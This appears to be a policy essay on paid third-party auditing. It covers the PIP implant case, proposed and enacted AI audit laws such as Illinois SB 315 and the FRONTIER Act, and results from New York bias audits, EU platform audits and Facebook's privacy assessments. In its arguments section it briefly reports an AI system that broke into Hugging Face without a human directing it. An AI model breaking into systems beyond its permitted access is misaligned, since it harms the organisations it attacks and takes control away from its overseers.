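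Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it would have discovered from PIP's invoices and delivery notes that the company was not using the approved silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court said that whether patients could claim damages depended on each country's law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence.

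A court in Toulon held the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeals court, which found the company negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has always said that it was itself a victim of the fraud. Germany's highest civil court also accepted, in a 2020 case, that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients, so the two countries' legal positions are closer than they first appeared.

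A criminal court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. PIP had gone into liquidation in 2010 and could pay almost nothing, and its insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. The certifier was the only party left with enough money to compensate women elsewhere, which explains why they pursued it so hard. The case also fits the auditor's *p × L* calculation. The cost of a false pass can be very large, but if it arrives ten or fifteen years later, after several courts have disagreed about whether it is due, it will have little influence on an auditor deciding whether to open the invoice file.

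The trial records are good evidence of how this audit failed, but they can't show how often notified bodies miss such frauds. Undiscovered frauds don't lead to lawsuits, and neither do audits that deter manufacturers from fraud.

The EU responded by requiring more auditing. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which took effect in 2021, requires a notified body to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. These checks address what went wrong at PIP much more directly than another review of documents would have, but the manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays for the visit.

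## AI audit laws: what they require and who gains

Lawmakers writing audit rules for AI have mostly kept the arrangement in which the client pays the auditor, even after cases like PIP. Many of the new rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. American laws generally cover developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and put the heaviest duties on those that also have large revenues.

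The rules differ most in what has to be checked. Some would only require an auditor to check whether a company followed the law or its own safety plan. A bill before Congress would also make the biggest companies hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether the plan is good enough.

| Rule | Who has to buy | What the outsider checks | Who chooses and pays | After a bad result |
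|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the Act | The developer | Published summary, and possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 (proposed) | Frontier developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own safety plan | The developer | Published summary, and possible fines of up to $1 million a day |
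| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (proposed) | Frontier developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate | The developer chooses a licensed IVO, but the bill has no rule on pay | Recommended fixes, and possible suspension of the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of some biometric systems and of AI in products such as medical devices | Compliance with the AI Act | The maker, from a list of notified bodies | No certificate, so no sale |
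| EU code for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it and make the most capable models | The model's risks | The developer | The developer has to take the result into account |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Model safety | The company | Nothing enforceable |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on July 7, 2026. Latham & Watkins' client note *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. California and New York have similar laws, but they only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

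All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers in Illinois will have to publish and follow a framework, a document explaining how they measure and reduce these risks. From January 1, 2028, they must also hire an auditor every year.

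The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. Since the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the audit checks whether a company followed its framework, but not whether the framework was adequate. For example, a framework might commit the company to asking each new model ten questions about biological weapons. The company would pass if the auditor confirmed that staff asked the questions and recorded the answers, even if ten questions were far too few.

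Illinois tries to keep the auditor independent by barring either side from having a financial interest in the other and barring the developer from making payment depend on the results. The second rule stops a developer from withholding the fee after a bad report, but a developer that dislikes an honest report can still pay in full and hire another auditor the next year. The auditor therefore still has future business to lose, which was the *V* in the earlier arithmetic. Latham & Watkins mention no rotation of auditors, random assignment or government re-check of their work. Even Gujarat's old system, which produced many false readings, stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

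Publication may help. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The auditor has access to unredacted material, though the developer can restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. Outsiders will be able to see that an auditor found a problem, but they will have a harder time telling whether a clean report came from a careful company or a lenient auditor.

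Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum fine is $3 million, at most 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the audit, so bad publicity will probably worry developers more than the fine.

### The federal bill

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a more ambitious proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It contains two audit mandates.

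The federal audit in section 4 resembles the Illinois audit, including the ban on payments that depend on results. It would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out. For example, a start-up that has spent $1 billion on AI but sells little could meet the federal threshold but not the state one. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, but officials would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which limits how weak a company can make its own. The fines are also much larger than in Illinois, up to $365 million for a single violation that lasted a year.

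Section 5 applies only to the biggest developers, who would have to retain an IVO to continually judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines that as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

An independent verification organization (IVO) might have to weigh the medical discoveries a model could speed up against a small chance that it helps somebody cause an epidemic, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which is sympathetic to outside assessment, warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about the same model, which would make a dishonest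 one harder to detect.

The reporting rules are stricter than in Illinois. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to get a report softened before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model.

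Officials could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This rule comes closest to a back-check, but officials don't have to order the assessment. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings, and auditors knew they would.

### How the bill treats IVOs

As drafted, section 4 bans payments tied to results, but section 5, which covers the stronger audit, does not. The Department of Commerce could close this gap, since it would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest and funding rules for IVOs.

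The department would also have to find that each IVO is independent of the AI industry, which will be difficult when a handful of AI companies are its only customers for the mandated work. To reduce that dependence, Congress could have the department collect the IVOs' fees from developers and have officials assign the IVO, as the Gujarat researchers did with their central pool. The bill would already have Commerce charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

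The bill is most generous to vendors in its liability rules. A licensed IVO would be immune from federal and state lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from its willful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it as a matter of law. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a law that shields the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

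Congress could protect IVOs by capping damages instead of nearly abolishing them. Some protection is arguably justified, because a catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, which no IVO could pay and few insurers would cover, so sensible firms might otherwise stay out of the business. The EU generally requires notified bodies that certify AI to carry liability insurance. In the auditor's calculation, the prospect of $1 million in damages was enough to make an honest report cheaper, and immunity removes that incentive.

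The remaining check on an IVO is the threat of losing its license. Officials would have to revoke the license if the IVO departed materially from its approved methods, lost its independence, or let its methods become obsolete. They would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This last test is better than the paperwork scores that Medicare's agency used for years to grade hospital accreditors, because it concerns the quality of the IVO's judgment.

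The threat deters inspectors more when they have more clients. By the earlier arithmetic, an inspector with 15 clients and a 50 percent chance of losing one over an unfavorable report stays honest if the chance of exposure is above about 3 percent. With three clients, it has to be above 17 percent. Few companies are large enough to need an IVO, so an IVO may have only three clients even in a good year. Catastrophes are also too rare to expose many bad assessments, so the chance of exposure would depend almost entirely on how often officials check them.

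The license rule could also encourage IVOs to recommend a great many fixes, because an IVO keeps its license if it warned about the problem beforehand. Some of these fixes will be useful, but others will be there to protect the IVO, which will also be paid to review them.

### A market with one seller

The section 5 duty would begin one year after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client. The delay protects developers from having to comply before any IVO is licensed, but they might still have only one to choose from. If a second IVO took longer than a year to get through the licensing process, the first could charge more or less what it liked, much as the two approved makers did in the invented ship example.

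Slow licensing is a realistic worry. The EU had a shortage of notified bodies when its medical device rules took effect, and the American office that would license IVOs does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line among the definitions. The new under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, for IVO licenses and for deciding which changes to a model count as substantial.

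The sponsors seem to have anticipated some of this. An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, which would give small testing firms a way to enter the market. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to entry.

Connecticut has taken up the IVO idea as a pilot. A pilot can show whether capable organizations come forward and whether they judge similar cases consistently, which would be useful to know before Congress requires anyone to buy their services. It is unlikely to show whether IVOs prevent catastrophes.

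### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But on September 16 the Energy and Commerce chair, Brett Guthrie, declined to commit to a date and said a vote might not come until next year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*).

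The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, where Democrats will have taken over the majority. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress was already asking the new Congress to set such standards in early November.

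### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets makers check their own systems for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It requires certification by an outside organisation, called a notified body, mainly for two kinds of system. The first is biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers have not fully applied the official technical standards. The second is AI that is part of a product that already needs outside certification, such as a medical device or a lift.

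The maker picks and pays the notified body, as PIP did. The notified body can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and the maker cannot legally sell the system in the EU without one. That is a far heavier consequence than a fine, so the maker has a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

None of this has started yet. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Testing companies that had hired staff for the earlier dates will have to wait at least another year for customers who are legally required to use them.

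The most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models themselves and to have independent outsiders evaluate them.

The code lets a developer skip outside evaluators if the new model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The second exception is sensible because it keeps scarce evaluators from holding up a release to charge more. But a developer could also offer unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable applied. A worrying result does not automatically stop a release, but the developer has to consider it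 when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

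The original text had no deadlines. In December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
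| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that an auditor might check them against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has learned anything.

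The accord is voluntary, but it may shape the market for the safety mandates that follow. Six rich companies are looking for auditors in the same few weeks, and few firms are qualified. The firms they hire will have spent a year inside the companies when the Illinois requirement begins in 2028, and will be the obvious choice for that work. If those auditors turn out to be undemanding, they may still end up doing the Illinois audits.

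### Who would gain

The direct market for frontier audits is small. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year (both figures are hypothetical), the total would be $50 million. That would be a lot of money for a small testing firm, but very little compared with the £18.8 billion that the British government has forecast for the UK's AI assurance industry by 2035.

That forecast deserves some suspicion, because it comes from the department whose roadmap aims to grow the industry. In 2024 the same department estimated that 524 British firms were selling AI assurance, adding about £1 billion to the economy, and thought the market could pass £6.5 billion by 2035. The newer forecast is nearly three times that. Most of the money in either forecast would have to come from ordinary businesses buying checks on the AI they use, because there are too few frontier developers to supply it.

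Individual auditors could still do very well. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because traditional auditors lack AI safety expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. It urges developers to start looking now, which is probably sound advice, though the firm also sells compliance advice to developers.

An auditor with few rivals can charge more, but it can also be stricter because its clients have fewer alternatives, as was slightly the case at New York's isolated emissions stations. But AI audits also have few buyers. An auditor with three equal-sized clients would lose a third of its income if one left, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

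Several organizations have asked for rules of this kind or welcomed them. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the federal bill as the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. The bill would write Fathom's favored model into law, but a campaign group can want that without expecting to sell audits.

Testing companies have a more obvious commercial interest in audit laws. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Germany's TÜV Association called for independent testing of high-risk AI. Its members include the company that certified the breast implant maker PIP. The final law lets most makers of high-risk AI check their own systems, so the testers got much less than they wanted.

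OpenAI's support is more surprising, since it would be paying for the audits. In June it published its own proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois requirements into federal law and then override the states, which lawyers call preemption. A company that already has to satisfy the three state laws would give up little by accepting the same requirements in a federal one, and it would avoid whatever laws other states might pass.

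The bill doesn't fit very well with the more cynical reading that large developers want costly rules to keep out smaller rivals. Its audits would apply only above high thresholds, which officials could raise but not lower, so the cost would fall on the leading developers first. It would also be hard to show that OpenAI's stated concern about safety is insincere, and a motive alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

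### Preemption and the June draft

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay by a supporter, describes the FRONTIER Act as the frontier-oversight core of an earlier 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

The bipartisan draft AI bill would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

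The July bill overrides state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving states free to legislate on subjects such as privacy and child safety. Rep. Trahan's office says this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the draft. The narrower bill would still probably displace the Illinois audit, which deals with the same risks. Some developers would then face a federal audit with large fines instead of a state audit with small ones, and the biggest would also have to hire an IVO. Illinois law already lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent.

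### The arguments for and against

The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside audits could reduce conflicts of interest inside AI developers and bring in a wider range of expertise. A 2026 incident illustrates these conflicts. An OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without a human directing it. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that staff had raised security concerns months earlier, that executives had pressed for faster testing, and that the testing went ahead without proper security checks.

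An outsider with access to those discussions and a duty to report to the government might have made the warnings harder to ignore. A yearly check on whether OpenAI had followed its own framework might have missed the warnings. The incident is therefore a better argument for the IVO in section 5 than for the Illinois audit, because the IVO's scope includes a company's internal use of its models.

Some critics would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks requires strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The bill fits poorly with this approach, since it would remove nearly all liability from the one private body that judges the danger. Liability could also lead developers to buy insurance, which would give insurers their own reason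 to inspect them.

President Trump opposes federal legislation and doubts that outsiders can audit AI models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after the September meeting, where the companies promised to hire outside auditors. His objection has some merit because AI evaluations are hard to design, but it applies equally to audits that companies choose and audits that the law requires.

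OpenAI's blueprint notes that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defense that no private company can match. This is a stronger objection to private auditors, though OpenAI doesn't present it as one, because a government laboratory may be the only competent inspector for some of the worst risks. An IVO could confirm that a developer had worked with such a laboratory, but it could not do the test itself.

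Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets, and the drafters have largely accommodated them. Illinois lets developers redact published reports and control how auditors handle documents, and the federal bill has similar provisions. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they make it harder for outsiders to notice a poor audit.

No developer has yet undergone an audit under the Illinois law, and no IVO holds a federal license. The laws and the lobbying therefore show who could earn rent but not whether anyone will, and they contain no evidence that audits make AI safer. The bill would produce some evidence if Congress passed it. Starting in 2028, officials would give Congress and the president yearly totals of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, though the bill doesn't require them to publish the totals. The Government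 Accountability Office would report on the market for IVOs, but the bill doesn't require it to find out what they charge.

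## What AI audit duties already in force have produced

Outside frontier AI, companies have faced mandatory checks on their software for years. Employers in New York City have needed bias audits for some hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU have published yearly audits since late 2024. Starting in 2013, Facebook had to have an outside assessor review its privacy program. Like the Illinois audit, those reviews checked whether a company was following a program it had designed itself, though they did not concern AI.

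### The calculation New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

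The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

Selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

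Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could publish that number and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio can also change sharply when groups are small. In the city's own worked example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids misleading numbers but leaves those applicants with no information.

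The auditor cannot have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the client still pays the auditor, and the vendor often supplies the data. In the city's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor records from several of its customers.

### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits at 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants at 13 (about 3 percent).

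That does not mean that 95 percent were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and two companies using identical software can correctly reach different answers. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the rules don't apply, or is ignoring them, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

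Employers also have a financial reason to stay quiet. The most that one violation a day could cost over a year is:

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500

A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio could help somebody bring one.

### What the bias audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Wright's team had found that 96 percent of individual ratios were above 0.8, but an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low one to count toward the 53 percent.

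The ratios are often unreliable because applicants don't have to state their race or sex. Some of this information was missing in 83 percent of the audits. In the example above, suppose another 50 people applied without giving their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

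For the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how those applicants could have changed the ratios. Under the extreme assumption that all of them belonged to one group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent. The published ratios therefore aren't enough to determine whether these tools favor some groups.

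Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows test data when there are too few real records, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers can also rely on an audit that pools records from other companies, even if it includes few or none of their own. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its checks, and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor failed a tool.

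The law did create business for auditors. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company built to automate the required tests. But 11 auditors produced the 44 reports, an average of four each over 16 months, and three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half. Employers may have commissioned other audits without posting them. Even so, the market does not appear to produce large rents, and automation should push prices down further.

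### The state checks the city's checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

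The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had identified. Because the department mostly waits for complaints, and its helpline loses most of them, it is poorly placed to say that violations are rare. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account of the review matches DLA Piper's.

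Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. The study will not cover private employers, the audit law's main subject.

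Wright and colleagues concluded that the law's design makes it impossible to tell whether it has reduced discrimination against applicants, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. The law relies on applicants reading the audits and avoiding biased employers, but Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the same project, says job seekers can't be expected to find or use them. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

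Connecticut borrowed from New York's law but will require written notices instead of audits, starting in October 2027 (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Courts there may still consider an employer's bias testing as evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. This ban targets the harm directly, but someone still has to detect the discrimination.

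### Two rounds of platform audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have to assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal posts or harm to elections, and take steps to reduce them. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative," and a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative.

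Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four accounting firms, audited Google and Meta. Smaller firms also got some of the work. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the leading auditors under the New York law, audited Wikipedia.

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), from a KPMG magazine, counts the overall opinions, and KPMG (2026) gives the ratings for separate duties:

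| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published reports | 19 | 21 |
| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

Some rows look alarming and others reassuring, but the results are consistent. If an auditor rated 40 duties and each had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative rating, the chance of at least one negative rating would be 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92 percent. In the second round, 19 of 21 platforms (90 percent) received at least one negative rating.

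KPMG, which competes for this work, describes the change between the rounds as a steady improvement. The platforms may have fixed problems after the first audits, but the second round also included four new platforms, and some of the auditors had changed. KPMG acknowledges that the European Commission's investigations limited the overall conclusions.

X's auditor, FTI, had been tougher than most. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, FTI gave X unfavorable findings even on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired another firm, BDO, for the next round. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and one case can't prove X's motive. Still, tough auditors can be expected to lose clients who are free to leave, and other auditors will have noticed the switch.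 The Act lets an auditor keep a client for up to ten years, compared with three under Gujarat's old system.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate database of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any auditor had reported, so the audits did not uncover these problems, though they may have added evidence.

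### Who sets the test, and the place of the Big Four

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, analyzed the EU's rules before any platform had published an audit. They expected the Big Four accounting firms to dominate the market. These firms audited 497 of the S&P 500 companies in 2017, and their founders had profited from compulsory audits. William Welch Deloitte and Edwin Waterhouse helped write the 1868 British law that required railways to use a form of accounting in which their firms specialized, and both firms became major railway auditors.

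The EU's rules bar auditors from consulting for the platform on the matters they audit and from charging fees that depend on the result. But a sentence added after the draft allows the same firm to do both a platform's financial audit and its Digital Services Act audit. Terzis and colleagues doubted that a firm would readily publish a negative report about a company whose accounts it also audits.

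They were more worried about the benchmarks, the specific tests that turn a vague duty into something an auditor can check, which the platform itself proposes. For instance, the Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content in a timely manner. A platform might define "timely" as seven days, and the auditor would then check whether staff met that target. An auditor who thinks seven days is too long can say so, but under the rules such remarks are grounds for a rating of "positive with comments," not a negative one. An auditor can also decline to judge a duty by explaining why it was impossible to audit, which could exclude the hardest questions, such as a platform's effect on elections.

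The record so far supports only part of their forecast. Auditors, including large accounting firms, published negative findings about nearly every platform. But DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) confirms that platforms write their own benchmarks. It also counts the published benchmarks as a useful disclosure, since outsiders can at least see how easy the test was.

There is little evidence on whether the audits have helped users. Arning describes how two civil society groups compared the platforms' own risk reports, which are separate from the audit reports, across both rounds. The groups found no meaningful progress in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate, work the audits were supposed to push them to improve. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined audits of three duties, including the limits on profiling children, and note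 that little is known about whether the audits ensure compliance.

### Facebook's clean reports

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. One charge was that Facebook said it had checked the security of apps in its Verified Apps program when it had not. Facebook settled, and the final order of 2012 required it to run a privacy program and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC to do the assessments.

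In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data for a firm linked to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends, so the quiz gathered data on as many as 87 million people. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015, and most users learned of it in March 2018.

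PwC's report for February 2013 to February 2015, which covers the period when Kogan was collecting the data, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its next report, which covers the period when Facebook learned what Kogan had done, reached the same conclusion.

PwC reached these conclusions partly because it tested a list of controls that Facebook had drawn up. One safeguard against misuse required app developers to agree to Facebook's terms. The FTC later alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access, and that the money a developer brought in influenced how strictly Facebook enforced the terms. An assessor could confirm that developers had accepted the terms without learning that the terms offered little protection. Much of the friends' data also reached the app through settings that Facebook had designed to share it.

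*The New York Times* reported in 2018 that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how two device makers handled users' data. The public version had that passage blacked out. The FTC had the full version but did not act on it publicly at the time.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the order, which a court approved in 2020. The FTC can now approve or remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers say. The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance. Users who sued separately settled for $725 million.

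The new assessor was more critical. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program, and it proposed further restrictions, including a ban on making money from the data of users under 18. Meta, Facebook's parent company, contested the proposed restrictions. The inspection terms had changed while the company stayed much the same, so this is some evidence that the terms matter, although the new assessor was also looking at a larger program with more to criticize.

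### Plenty of audits, few measures of harm

Researchers can count how many audits took place under each regime and, in varying detail, read the conclusions. They have much less information about the people the audits were meant to protect:

| Regime | What the records count | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | Audits posted, impact ratios | Whether employers discriminate less than before |
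| EU platforms | Ratings for each duty | How much less illegal or harmful material users see |
| Facebook privacy | Assessments completed, controls tested | How many users' data reached people who should not have had it |

The New York ratios come closest to measuring outcomes because they describe what happened to applicants. But they begin when the law does, so they can't be compared with an earlier period, and the employers missing from the data may have the worst ratios.

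### Is weak enforcement to blame?

Supporters of auditing can reply that these results come from regulators not following up, rather than from auditing itself. The Gujarat experiment gives this argument some support, since plants cut pollution partly because the regulator was willing to punish the worst polluters.

New York City rarely looked for violations, and the comptroller found many more than the city had in the same documents. If the city checked every large employer and fined those without audits, it would probably get far more audits. But the audits would still have no pass mark, many would lack data on applicants' race and sex, and an employer could still avoid the duty by giving the software's score slightly less weight.

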